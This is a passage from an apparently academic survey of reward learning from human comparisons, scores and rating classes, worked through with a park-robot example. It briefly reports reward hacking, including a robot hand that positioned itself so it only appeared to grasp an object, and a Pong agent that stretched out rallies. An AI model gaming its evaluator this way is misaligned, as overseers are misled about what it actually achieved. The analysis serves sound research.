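The loss keeps falling as the flower penalty grows past its true value, because a larger penalty raises the probability the model assigns to the correct answers. If the rater never makes a mistake, the best fit is an infinite penalty. In practice, Christiano and colleagues also penalise large weights in the neural network, which stops the flower penalty from growing without limit but does not identify its true value.

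The rater's mistakes can determine w2. If the rater prefers A to B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the log-odds are almost exactly 1, so w2 is −5. As with the frequencies of walks, this works only if the mistakes follow the formula.

When outcomes depend on chance, comparisons from a perfectly consistent rater may not be enough to determine the best policy. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) with a choice between a safe action, which always gives 0, and a risky one, which is equally likely to give a loss of 10 or a win. The risky action is better on average if the win is worth 11, but worse if it is worth 9. In both cases, a rater who compares single outcomes by their rewards prefers the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss, so the learner can't determine which action is better from any number of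 these comparisons.

### Several reward models and a choice of questions

A neural network can fit a few hundred comparisons in many ways, and these fits may assign different rewards to behaviour the rater has not seen. Christiano and colleagues therefore train an ensemble, usually of three reward models. Each model gets its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appear several times in a sample and others not at all. They put the models' outputs on a common scale and use the average as the agent's reward. They also hold back about 37 percent of the comparisons from each model to check that it has not just memorised its training data.

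The ensemble helps to choose questions too. The program draws ten times as many pairs of segments as it needs, has each model predict the rater's answer, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. In the park, suppose that the three models put w2 at −3, −5 and −7. Their probabilities for the three possible questions are:

| Question | w2 = −3 | w2 = −5 | w2 = −7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.953 |
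| A over C | 0.500 | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| B over C | 0.731 | 0.953 | 0.993 |

The program would show the rater A and B. This is sensible here because only the answer to this comparison could rule out the first model's mistake. All three models already predict that B will beat C, so comparing that pair would largely waste the rater's time.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement between the models is only a rough guide to which pairs are worth asking about. The models may disagree about a pair because the clips are confusing, in which case the rater will find them confusing too. They may also disagree about behaviour that the agent will soon abandon. An ideal method would estimate how much each answer is likely to improve the agent. *APRIL* comes closer to this, but such estimates take much more computation.

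### The constant that comparisons miss

Suppose the park learner shows only clips of four steps. One clip has four path steps and a return of −4, and the other has three path steps, one flower step and a return of −8. The rater prefers the first with probability 0.982. Adding a constant c to the reward for every step changes both returns by 4c, so their difference is still 4 and the probability is still 0.982. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore contain no information about c.

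The routes have different lengths, however, and c changes their returns by 8c for A, 5c for B and 4c for C. This is enough to change which one is best:

| c | w1 | w2 | Return of A | Return of B | Return of C | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1 | −3 | 8 | 1 | −4 | Stay on the path forever |
| 0 | −1 | −5 | −8 | −9 | −12 | Route A |
| −1 | −2 | −6 | −16 | −14 | −16 | Route B |
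| −4 | −5 | −9 | −40 | −29 | −28 | Route C |

All four reward functions predict the same answers to every question about clips of equal length. They lead to different behaviour because the robot's task ends when it reaches the exit. The robot should get out quickly, through the flowers if necessary, if every step carries a large penalty, but it should never leave if steps on the path earn a reward.

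The problem disappears if every episode (one attempt at the task) lasts equally long, because the constant then adds the same amount to every trajectory and cannot change their order. Christiano and colleagues made all their episodes effectively the same length, or endless, but for another reason. Many standard tasks end when the robot falls over or the player dies, which reveals part of the goal. An agent that earns a small positive reward at every step will learn to stay upright to prolong the episode, even without feedback from the rater.

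In the robot tasks, the researchers replaced these endings with a penalty in the true reward, which the agent had to learn about from comparisons. In the Atari games, they stopped telling the agent when it had lost a life or when a game had ended. They also covered the score on the screen, because the reward model could otherwise have learned to read it.

The end of an episode can reveal a lot about the task, as the documentation of imitation, a software library that includes the 2017 method, shows with two popular test problems. In one, the learner balances a pole on a cart, and the episode ends if the pole falls. In the other, it drives a car up a hill, and the episode ends at the top. A learner can solve either problem by finding out only whether the reward per step is positive or negative. By default, the library does not run the method on tasks of variable length.

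Removing early endings also made a common preprocessing step safe. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to have an average of zero and a fixed spread, because comparisons do not determine the average and the scale does not affect which policy is best. In the original park, setting the average over path and flower steps to zero would make the reward for path steps positive, so the robot would do best by walking up and down the path forever.

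*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* suggests that this weakness of the Bradley–Terry model may partly explain why researchers so often use episodes of fixed length. In its experiments on small grid worlds where episodes end at a goal, the model of summed rewards performed "catastrophically poorly" without a correction, with human as well as simulated preferences. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes one correction, which is to pretend that the agent stays in the final state forever and gets a reward of 0 at every step. In the park, the robot would stand at the exit. A clip of it standing there has a return of 0 whatever c is, so a comparison between standing and walking does reveal c.

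### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. They also ran the method with synthetic labels, which came from a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true return. This program makes no errors, and its preferences depend only on return, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes a rater's do. Comparing the results from synthetic and human labels therefore shows roughly how much human imperfection reduces performance.

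The eight robot tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and included balancing a pendulum, reaching for a point with an arm, and running with various bodies. A human rater answered 700 questions for each task. With these labels, the agents performed nearly as well as those that learned from the true reward on all eight tasks, although their training was less stable. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient.

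With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better on average than agents trained on the true reward. This is odd, because the labels contain no information that the true reward lacks. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it also credits behaviour that usually comes just before a reward. They add that the cause may be a difference in reward scale or in a setting that encourages exploration.

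Human raters did better than synthetic ones on one robot task, which used a four-legged body called Ant. The humans had instructions to prefer an ant standing upright. The true reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but the human judgements were more useful to the agent.

The seven Atari games were harder, and each human rater's agent had 5,500 comparisons to learn from. The results varied a lot between games:

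- **BeamRider and Pong:** 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match or come close to learning from the true score.
- **Seaquest and Qbert:** Synthetic labels nearly matched the true score in the end, but took longer. With human labels, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert.
- **Space Invaders and Breakout:** Synthetic labels never matched the true score, though the agents improved substantially.
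- **Enduro:** Human labels did better than the true score.

On most games, human labels worked about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 percent fewer synthetic labels. The researchers mention several possible reasons, including simple errors and contractors judging the same game differently. Another reason they mention, which is unrelated to how well people judge, is that contractors did much of their work at one time, so too many labels came from one stage of training.

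Qbert is a clearer case of a judgement problem. The player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colours, and a clip of under two seconds can be hard to understand. A rater who could see the whole game might have judged it well.

In Enduro, a racing game, the agent gets points for overtaking, but an agent that drives at random almost never overtakes anyone. The raters also preferred clips in which the car merely made progress towards the next car, which gave the agent something to learn from at the start. Its success does not mean that the raters knew better than the score what counts as good driving, since the researchers measured success by the score. DQN, another algorithm, got a comparable result by learning from the true score, so the raters mainly made up for a weakness in the algorithm the researchers used.

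These experiments support the method on tasks where a person can see what matters in the clip. Christiano and colleagues partly ensured this by removing the original robot tasks' penalty on large torques (turning forces in the joints), because raters cannot see torques on film. Each task had only one run with human labels, while the other results were averaged over three to five runs, and one of the researchers did the rating for two of the robot tasks. Small differences between the results with human and synthetic labels therefore do not mean much.

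Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) described the failures more plainly in *Learning through human feedback*, a post on DeepMind's website, reporting that the method did not work at all in a couple of games, such as Qbert and Breakout. In a 2018 follow-up, Ibarz and colleagues used demonstrations to improve the method. They first trained the agent on human play and then added comparisons in which the human's play always beat the agent's, as Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) describe in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. This brings back an assumption about the demonstrator's skill, because an agent that becomes better than the human will still receive comparisons that favour the human.

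### Behaviour that nobody had written a reward for

The method is most useful where no reward function exists. Christiano and colleagues trained Hopper to do backflips, landing upright each time, with 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a rater's time. They trained Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, to move forward on one leg with 800 comparisons. In Enduro, they used about 1,300 comparisons to train a car to keep level with other cars instead of passing them. It did so for much of the time, though changes in the background disrupted this behavior.

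OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares the backflip learned from human feedback with one learned from a hand-written reward. The researchers spent two hours writing a formula that combined the robot's rotation, height and movement, and it produced a less elegant backflip. The agent that learned from comparisons needed about 70 hours of simulated experience, which passed much faster than real time. The comparison between the two backflips is informal, and the researchers themselves supplied the feedback for all three new behaviours.

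The same post describes a failure in which a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold itself between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier for raters to judge. The raters had correctly reported what they saw, and the reward model had learned from their reports to reward the appearance of a grasp.

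Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run took about a day on a rented machine and cost roughly $25 in computing. The 5,000 or so comparisons took about five hours, which came to $36 at the US minimum wage. Raters took three to five seconds on average to make each comparison and saw less than 1 percent of what the agent did. Since the comparisons now cost about as much as the computing, Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns. Leike and colleagues, however, thought that the number would have to fall before the method could be applied to real-world problems.

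### Removing parts of the method

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and retrained the agents to find out which parts mattered. They used synthetic labels, 700 for each robot task and about 5,500 for each game. The tests therefore measure how the parts affect learning from a consistent rater, and they may understate the importance of parts that mainly protect against human error. In one test, they replaced the comparisons with the true return of each segment, which amounts to learning from perfect scores.

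Clips worked much better than single frames on the robot tasks, where single frames would have required considerably more comparisons to reach the same results. Longer clips were more informative per comparison but less informative per frame. The researchers also noticed that people needed a moment to understand even a very short clip, and that beyond this the time they took grew in proportion to the clip's length. They chose the shortest clips for which the initial delay no longer dominated.

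Choosing questions by disagreement had mixed results. On some tasks, the agents learned less well from these questions than from random ones. Wilson and colleagues, by contrast, found a tenfold saving on the hill-climbing car, but their random questions were unusually bad because they often showed two nearly identical runs.

The ensemble's contribution is harder to determine. The test with a single reward model also used randomly chosen questions, because measuring disagreement requires several models. Any change in performance could come from either difference.

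The most striking failures came when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies that repeated the same movements. The early clips had come from an agent that played at random. The reward model learned from them that missing the ball is bad, but it got no feedback on the kind of play that the agent later developed, and it overestimated the reward for long rallies. The agent was trained to maximize this predicted reward, so it kept the rallies going.

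The park robot could fail in the same way. Suppose a rater has compared clips of paths and flower beds, and the reward model has learned that fewer flowers are better. If the robot later discovers the pond, the model has to extrapolate, and it might well rate the pond above the flower beds because the pond has no flowers. A robot that follows this prediction will walk into the water. If the comparisons continue during training, the rater soon sees a clip of the robot in the pond next to one of it on the path, and the next version of the reward model can correct the mistake.

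## Scores of whole trajectories

A rater who correctly prefers route A to B and B to C has shown that a flower step is worse than four path steps, but not how much worse. If the rater also gives each route a number, the learner can calculate the penalty for a flower step. El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2012), in *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management*, developed such a method for telephone systems that talk to callers. They called it distance minimisation, because it finds the rewards whose sums are closest to the scores.

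Two groups studied the method more generally in 2016. El Asri, Geist and colleagues renamed it SBIRL in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Burchfiel and colleagues called it DM-IRL. The name "inverse reinforcement learning" is slightly misleading, because nobody has to demonstrate the task well. The trajectories can come from old logs or from a robot moving at random, as long as someone scores them afterwards.

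### From scores to weights

Both versions assume that the reward in each state is a weighted sum of features. Write φ(s) for the list of features of state s. The discounted feature totals of trajectory i are

mᵢ = φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …

With weights w, the return is w·mᵢ, which means each total times its weight, added up. The human-response model is that the score vᵢ equals the return plus an error:

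vᵢ = w·mᵢ + ηᵢ

The learner knows the scores and the totals but not the weights, so this is a linear regression. It chooses the weights that minimise the sum of the squared errors, Σ(vᵢ − w·mᵢ)². At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero, so

Σ mᵢ(vᵢ − w·mᵢ) = 0

If the rows of a matrix M hold the totals and a list v holds the scores, this condition is MᵀMw = Mᵀv. The estimate is therefore

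ŵ = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀv

In the park, the totals are the numbers of path and flower steps: 8 and 0 for route A, 4 and 1 for B, 2 and 2 for C. A perfect rater gives −8, −9 and −12, and the condition becomes

- 84·w1 + 8·w2 = −124
- 8·w1 + 5·w2 = −33

The solution is w1 = −1 and w2 = −5, which are the true weights. Scores determine these weights even if the rater makes no mistakes, whereas walks and comparisons determined them only if the person made mistakes at the right rate.

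The matrix MᵀM has an inverse only if the trajectories are varied enough. In the 2012 telephone system, one stage of the conversation always led back to the stage before it. The transitions into that stage and back always occurred together, so the regression could not separate their values. El Asri and colleagues added a penalty on large weights, which selects one of the possible solutions. When there are more features than trajectories, Burchfiel and colleagues use a penalty that sets most weights to zero.

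A learner might instead try to produce trajectories with the totals it is missing. Burchfiel and colleagues proved that finding a policy with a given set of totals is strongly NP-hard, so a fast method that always works is unlikely to exist.

### Where the scale puts zero

People rarely score on a scale that runs downwards from zero. Suppose the rater uses a scale from 0 to 20 and gives the routes 12, 11 and 8. Each score is exactly 20 more than the return, and the differences between routes are still correct. But the regression above has no intercept (a constant that it adds to every predicted score). Its equations are now

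- 84·w1 + 8·w2 = 156
- 8·w1 + 5·w2 = 27

and their solution is w1 = +1.58 and w2 = +2.87.

| Route | Score | Prediction without intercept | Prediction with intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12.67 | 12 |
| B | 11 | 9.20 | 11 |
| C | 8 | 8.90 | 8 |

Without an intercept, the regression must predict a score of 0 for a walk with no steps, although this rater would give it 20. It can then fit the high scores only by assigning each step a positive reward. The predicted scores still rank the three routes as the rater did, so a designer who checks only the ranking won't notice the problem. But the robot now gets a reward for every step, and a larger one for a flower step than for a path step. If it is free to wander, it gets the most reward by walking on the flowers indefinitely.

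Adding an intercept to the regression fixes this. With three unknowns and three scores, the regression gives w1 = −1, w2 = −5 and an intercept of 20. The designer can then discard the intercept, because it adds the same 20 points whatever the robot does.

The offset, like the constant that cannot be determined from comparisons, does no harm if every episode has the same length. But if all the scored trajectories have the same length, even a regression with an intercept cannot separate the offset from a reward per step, so a robot that later works on tasks of varying length could go wrong. Raters who use the scale differently would also need separate intercepts.

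### Paying the score at the end

El Asri and colleagues object to skipping the regression and rewarding the robot with its score when it finishes, because very different trajectories can end in the same state. All three park routes end at the exit, and a reward that depends only on the state can give the exit only one value. If this value is the average score, −9.67, and other states have zero reward, the robot has no reason to prefer one route to another, and it can avoid the negative reward by never leaving the park.

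The designer could avoid this problem by including a record of the whole walk in the state. But the learner would then need a score for every possible record, whereas it can use the weights −1 and −5 to calculate the return of routes that nobody has scored.

Some learning algorithms can use a trajectory's score without assigning it to a state. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, note that a policy gradient method needs only the total reward of each trajectory. But every trajectory must be scored, and the number of trajectories needed can grow exponentially with their length if good behaviour is hard to find by trial and error. Efroni and colleagues therefore estimate the reward by regression too, while the agent chooses what to try next. They prove that the total return the agent loses compared with optimal behaviour grows roughly with the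 square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

Scoring every trajectory is practical when a program does it. *SeekJudge* (2026) describes such a system for training agents that operate computers. It combines a score for the whole attempt with the average of its step scores, since a sum would reward longer attempts. The system then subtracts the mean reward of eight attempts at the same goal, which also removes any constant offset, and gives every step of an attempt the same credit.

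*Reward Shaping for Statistical Optimisation of Dialogue Management* (El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin, 2013) compares end-of-dialogue rewards with distance minimisation and reward shaping on a system that recommends restaurants, using simulated users and scores. Reward shaping estimates how well dialogues go from each state and rewards moves to better states. After training on 600 dialogues, the average scores on new dialogues were 0.13 for reward shaping, 0.06 for distance minimisation and 0.01 for end-of-dialogue rewards. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.1, so the order could be due to chance.

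### How much harm scoring errors do

Burchfiel and colleagues proved a limit on how much return the robot can lose through errors in the scores. Let δ be the largest error in any score, and ε the largest difference between a score and the regression's prediction of it. Write V(π*) for the expected true return of the best policy, and V(π̂) for that of the policy that is best under the learned reward. Then

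V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2(δ + ε)

The factor of 2 appears because the learned reward can undervalue the best policy by δ + ε and overvalue another policy by the same amount.

The bound requires the feature expectations of both policies to lie in the convex hull of the scored trajectories' totals, meaning that each is a weighted average of those totals. Outside the hull, the possible error grows. For example, it can be twice as large for a route with twice as many steps of each kind as a scored route.

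Suppose the park rater rounds to the nearest multiple of 5 and gives every route −10. The regression then finds w1 = −1.29 and w2 = −3.93, and a robot choosing among the three routes takes B, which loses 1 compared with A. Here δ is 2 and ε is 0.90, so the bound allows a loss of up to 5.8.

On the scale from 0 to 20, the offset counts as a scoring error, so δ is 20 and the bound rises to 43.6. The bound does not limit the damage from an endless walk through the flowers, because that walk is not an average of the three routes and so lies outside the hull.

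Burchfiel and colleagues say that everything in the analysis except the scoring error is easy to calculate once the regression is done. This seems too optimistic, because checking whether the best policy lies in the hull requires knowing the true weights.

More scores do not reduce δ, which is the largest error. El Asri and colleagues assume instead that the errors average zero, that the trajectories are independent samples and that the true reward is a weighted sum of the d features. Random errors then cancel out as the number of trajectories n increases. With high probability, the expected squared error of the learned reward is at most about

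(λ_M / λ_m) × σ²d / n

leaving out smaller terms and a term for the required confidence. The spread of the scoring errors is σ. The two λs are eigenvalues, λ_M the largest for the average of φφᵀ over states and λ_m the smallest for the average of mmᵀ over trajectories. The bound is poor when λ_m is small, for example because the trajectories hardly ever enter a flower bed and so contain little information about w2.

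For the resulting policy, the expected squared loss of value is at most the same quantity multiplied by

2(C₁ + C₂) / (1 − γ)²

C₁ and C₂ are large if the truly best policy or the learned one often visits states that carried little weight in measuring the reward error. With γ = 0.9, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 100. Since the squared loss falls in proportion to 1/n, halving the bound on the loss itself takes four times as many scores. These results assume that the rater's errors average zero, so they do not cover the park rater with the scale from 0 to 20, whose errors are all +20.

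### Random worlds and satellite pictures

The main experiments used programs as raters. El Asri and colleagues generated random decision processes with 100 states, five actions and a reward between 0 and 1 for each state. With γ = 0.9, returns lay between 0 and 10. The program added a random error to each return and rounded the result to a whole number, to imitate a person scoring from 0 to 10. As the number of randomly generated trajectories rose from 100 to 1,000, the loss from using the learned reward fell towards zero.

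They then compared SBIRL with two methods that learn from the same trajectories without scores. Projection is a version of Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, and SCIRL treats the demonstrator's choices of action as a classification problem. The demonstrator acted optimally in some states and at random in the rest. To match SBIRL, the other methods needed a demonstrator who was optimal in roughly these shares of the states:

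| Method | 300 trajectories | 500 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | 60% | 80% |
| SCIRL | 40% | 55% |

SBIRL benefits from more trajectories, even bad ones, so learning from demonstrations required better demonstrations to match it. If a designer already has good demonstrations, paying someone to score them may be a waste of money.

Burchfiel and colleagues used a satellite picture divided into 1,350 squares, each with a reward set by hand: 10 for road, 1 for grass, 0 for dirt, −5 for shrubs and −10 for trees. The learner saw random trajectories and had five features, the estimated probabilities of the five types of ground. In the noisiest test, the program multiplied each score by a random factor between 0 and 2. After nine trajectories, the learned policy was still almost 0.8 times as good as the best one. With 30 trajectories and only five possible scores, the learned policy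 averaged more than 0.8 on the same measure.

These figures look better than they are, because Burchfiel and colleagues first subtracted the lowest reward from all the others. Trees then count as 0, grass as 11 and road as 20, so an agent that stays on grass forever already earns 0.55 times as much reward as one that stays on a road. The errors were also easy to handle, because a random factor that averages 1 does not bias the scores, and the five levels were evenly spaced, which a person's one-to-five star ratings may not be.

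In a harder test, the learner received about 63,000 features of the picture, with no indication of which were useful. With 30 exact scores it still reached more than 0.88, but larger scoring errors reduced performance noticeably. The method also learned from scored trips by three imperfect travellers on one half of the picture, one of which got stuck whenever it entered trees. It then performed well on the other half with different movement rules.

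*Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives* (2020) also reports that DM-IRL recovered the true rewards exactly when given exact scores, and that maximum-entropy IRL, which used no scores, did worse. This confirms that the regression works when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't show that people's scores satisfy those assumptions.

### Scores from real users

The 2012 telephone system provides more direct evidence about people. It booked visits from a technician, and users rated 740 calls from −1 to 1. El Asri and colleagues fitted rewards to 540 of these calls and predicted the ratings of the other 200 with an average error of 0.29. When they replaced the users' ratings with a formula based on task completion and recorded features such as the number of turns, the average error was 0.07.

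Part of the difference arose because some callers accepted an appointment other than the one they had planned, and rated the call badly. The system could not observe their plans and recorded only that they had booked, so the learned reward overrated these calls. The callers had judged correctly, but the features did not include the reason for their judgement. El Asri and colleagues did not train a policy on these rewards.

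The 2016 test did train one, although real ratings entered it only indirectly. El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2014), in *DINASTI*, describe the original data, in which 385 testers held 1,734 conversations with a French appointment system and rated each from 1 to 10. El Asri and colleagues fitted a model that predicts these ratings from the length of the dialogue, how often and how confidently the system recognised speech, and task completion. The model then scored simulated dialogues, from which SBIRL learned a reward. The table compares the resulting policies with one written by hand:

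| Policy | Predicted rating | Turns | Speech rejections | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 8.266 | 6.547 | 0.73 | 0.878 |
| SBIRL, 500 dialogues | 8.373 | 5.568 | 0.541 | 0.796 |
| SBIRL, 1,000 dialogues | 8.424 | 4.938 | 0.469 | 0.791 |
| SBIRL, 1,500 dialogues | 8.446 | 4.776 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Task completion here measures how well the agreed time suited the user and, with half the weight, the system. It fell by about 10 percent, while the dialogues became 27 percent shorter. El Asri and colleagues regard this as a better compromise, and the predicted rating rose by 0.18. But no real user rated a dialogue with the new policy, so the evidence that people would accept a less suitable appointment for a quicker call depends on how well the rating model captured that preference.

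The policy shortened dialogues, although it might have been expected to prolong them because the ratings started at 1 and the published regression has no intercept. One possible reason is that the state included the number of turns so far. The regression could therefore have given the early turns a high reward, which would work much like an intercept.

### What a near-optimal scorer has to get right

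Burchfiel and colleagues summarise the difference between scoring and demonstrating as follows:

| | DM-IRL | Traditional IRL |
|---|---|---|
| What the expert does | Scores trajectories | Performs trajectories |
| Optimality assumption | Near-optimal scorer | Near-optimal demonstrator |
| Planning required | Once, after finding the reward | To find the reward, then to find the policy |
| Whose movement rules the learner needs | Its own | Its own and the expert's |
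| Reward learned | The expert's | One that produces the expert's behaviour |

The row on planning applies only to the traditional methods that have to solve the planning problem repeatedly. The last row holds only if the optimality assumption is true.

"Near-optimal" is an odd description of a scorer, who does not choose between actions and only has to give a score close to the return. The scorer does not have to know that A is the best route, or even that other routes exist.

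As with comparisons, the scorer must weigh things as the designer would. If the person in a hurry scores the routes, the regression recovers that person's weights of −2 and −5 exactly, and the robot takes route B.

The method also assumes that the rater adds up the rewards of all the steps in a walk. Suppose a rater has the right weights but scores each walk by how pleasant it is per step. This rater gives A a score of −1, B −1.8 and C −3. The regression finds w1 = −0.12 and w2 = −1.36, so the penalty for a flower step is now about 11 times that for a path step, instead of 5 times. These weights predict every score to within 0.06 and the robot correctly takes A, so the designer sees no sign that they are wrong. But if repairs lengthen A to ten steps, B becomes the better route and the robot still takes A.

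Finally, the designer has to know which end of the scale is good. If a rater is used to school marks where 1 is the best, the regression fits the scores equally well, but a robot that maximises the result will aim for the trajectories the rater thinks are worst. All these errors are systematic, so they remain even if the rater always gives the same trajectory the same score, which people may not do.

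### Scoring without a reward for each step

A learner does not have to assume that people add up rewards. In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) predict the score of a whole attempt from a few measurements of it, without dividing the score among the steps. The robot then looks for the movement with the highest predicted score. A rater who averages rewards would cause no trouble for the three park routes, because the scores of −1, −1.8 and −3 put the routes in the right order.

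Daniel and colleagues chose scores over comparisons because a comparison provides only one bit of information. They cite a review of psychological experiments in which people could convey 1.6 to 3.9 bits when judging something that varied in one respect.

Their predictions come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a new attempt's score from those of similar attempts and gives the uncertainty of that estimate. The robot requests a rating only if this uncertainty is large compared with the rater's estimated inconsistency. In simulated tests where an arm had to pass through one point, the method did better with five ratings than maximum-entropy IRL did with five imperfect demonstrations. With two points, it did worse after five ratings but slightly better after ten.

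A real robot with a five-fingered hand learned to lift a box of metal bars. The model used only the forces at the fingertips, and a person rated grasps between −1,000 and 1,000. The robot made 150 attempts in each of three trials and learned a good grasp every time, after 6, 12 and 27 ratings. In the third trial a thumb joint failed, and the robot requested more ratings while it learned to grasp differently. With a simple handwritten reward based on the same forces, the robot also learned to lift the box, but not to keep it upright. The robot later used the model from the first trial to learn to grasp a pestle without any new ratings.

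Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015) state in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* that they were the human raters. They knew what the method needed, so other people might have given less useful scores.

Without rewards for single steps, the robot cannot identify which part of an attempt was good. The model is also less useful for attempts unlike any that the rater has scored, because its predictions then return to its starting assumption, a score of zero. In the park, this again makes the ranking of an unfamiliar route depend on where the rater's scale starts. The route ranks above all three scored routes if the rater gave them −8, −9 and −12, but below them if the rater gave them 12, 11 and 8.

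## Rating classes and feedback on single actions

A rater who scores the three park routes 12, 11 and 8, or −1, −1.8 and −3, ranks them correctly, but a learner that treats either set of scores as returns gets the wrong weights. Later methods therefore use less of the information in the scores. Some keep only their order, or ask the rater to choose one of a few classes, such as bad, neutral and good. Others treat the score as feedback on a single action.

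### From scores to classes

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, turn scores back into comparisons. If one trajectory has a higher score than another, they assume that the rater prefers it, and they fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry model. A rater whose scale starts at 20 then causes no trouble, and 100 scores yield 4,950 comparisons. To allow for careless scoring, Liu and colleagues do not treat these preferences as certain. If two scores differ by d, the reward model aims for a preference probability of

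1 − 1 / (2(d + 2)²)

The probability is 0.944 for A over B, whose scores differ by 1, and 0.986 for A over C. Liu and colleagues describe the probability as approaching 0.5 for similar scores, but under this formula it never falls below 0.875. If a rater mistakenly scores two equally good trajectories a tenth of a point apart, the formula still treats the difference as a fairly confident preference.

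In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) have a rater watch one segment and put it directly into one of n classes, numbered from 0 for the worst to n − 1 for the best. Rating classes let the rater say that two segments are both bad, whereas a comparison only lets them say which is better or that they are equal.

The human-response model now has to give the probability of each class. White and colleagues first rescale the predicted returns so that the worst rated segment has 0 and the best has 1. Boundaries b₀ = 0, b₁, …, bₙ = 1 divide this range into classes. For a segment with rescaled return x,

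P(class i) = exp(−k(x − bᵢ)(x − bᵢ₊₁)) / Σ exp(−k(x − bⱼ)(x − bⱼ₊₁))

where the sum runs over all classes j. If x lies between the boundaries of class i, one bracket is positive and the other negative, so the exponent is positive. For every other class it is zero or negative. The number k plays a similar part to the rationality coefficient.

The program sets the class boundaries so that each class contains as many segments as the rater assigned to it. It sorts the rated segments from lowest to highest predicted return, and if the rater called 20 of them bad, it places the first boundary halfway between the 20th and the 21st. A strict rater and a lenient one therefore get different boundaries, and the designer does not have to guess where "neutral" begins. Matching the counts does not ensure that the right segments fall into each class, so the program also adjusts the reward model to make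 the rater's labels as probable as possible, using a cross-entropy loss like the one for comparisons.

Suppose a rater calls route C bad, B neutral and A good. With the true weights, the rescaled returns are 0, 0.75 and 1, so the boundaries are 0.375 and 0.875. At k = 30, a value White and colleagues use to illustrate the formula, the model gives B a probability of 0.912 of being neutral and 0.088 of being good.

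The best number of classes is unclear. White and colleagues tested different numbers on two simulated robots, using a program that divided the range of possible returns into equal classes. On Walker, more classes gave better results, and with five or six, learning from ratings did better than learning from comparisons. On Quadruped, ratings beat comparisons with two or three classes but did worse as the number rose, perhaps because equal classes suited that task badly. One of the researchers also rated a running robot, Cheetah, with every number of classes from two to eight. Three to seven worked better than two or eight, possibly because it is hard to remember what each of eight classes means. But these ratings came from one person, with three runs for each number of classes, and the 20 participants in the user study chose between only two classes.

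White and colleagues mention two other weaknesses. Raters may put most segments in one class, which makes the reward harder to learn, and the method does not try to distinguish segments within a class.

### Ranking one trajectory from each class

The class-probability formula can also fit a wrong reward better than the true one. The probability of a middle class is highest near the centre of the range, so the fit improves if the reward model moves segments rated neutral there, whatever their true returns. In the park, the loss for the three ratings is 0.18 with the true weights of −1 and −5. If w2 is −7 instead, the returns are −8, −11 and −16, and route B moves from 0.75 to 0.625 on the rescaled range. The loss falls to 0.04, and it keeps falling as the flower penalty grows, because B gets closer to the exact middle.

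Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) prove in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that the older method's solutions can exclude the true reward. In their counterexample, the true reward places every segment of a class slightly above the centre. Another reward function then fits the ratings better, so the method excludes the true one.

Their own method, R4, has no boundaries. It draws one trajectory from each class, ranks them by predicted return from 0 to n − 1, and compares the ranks with the class numbers:

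loss = (1/n) Σ (rank − class)²

Suppose the reward model currently has w1 = 1 and w2 = 2.5:

| Route | Rating class | Predicted return | Rank | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 6.5 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. Ordinary ranks don't show which way to change the weights to reduce it, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the ranks the same. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which change smoothly with the returns. They show that lowering C's return relative to B's would reduce the loss. Once the three returns are in the right order, the ordinary ranks match the classes and the loss is zero.

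The true reward puts the trajectories in the right order, so it always has zero loss and is among R4's solutions. Kharyal and colleagues also prove that every solution gives higher returns to trajectories in higher classes. Any method that narrowed down the solutions further would need an extra assumption, which might rule out the true reward.

R4 may still not find the true reward, because many different weights give zero loss. With w1 = −1, every w2 below −4 does, which is the same range that two correct comparisons gave. Setting both weights to +1 also gives zero loss, since the returns are then 8, 5 and 4, but a robot with that reward would never leave the park.

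The proofs assume that ratings contain no noise, meaning that every trajectory in a higher class has a higher true return than every trajectory in a lower one. A rater violates this by even once calling route A neutral and route B good when B's return is not higher. The proofs also require that the reward model can represent the true reward. They still hold if the soft ranks are slightly wrong, by up to 0.45 when there are three classes.

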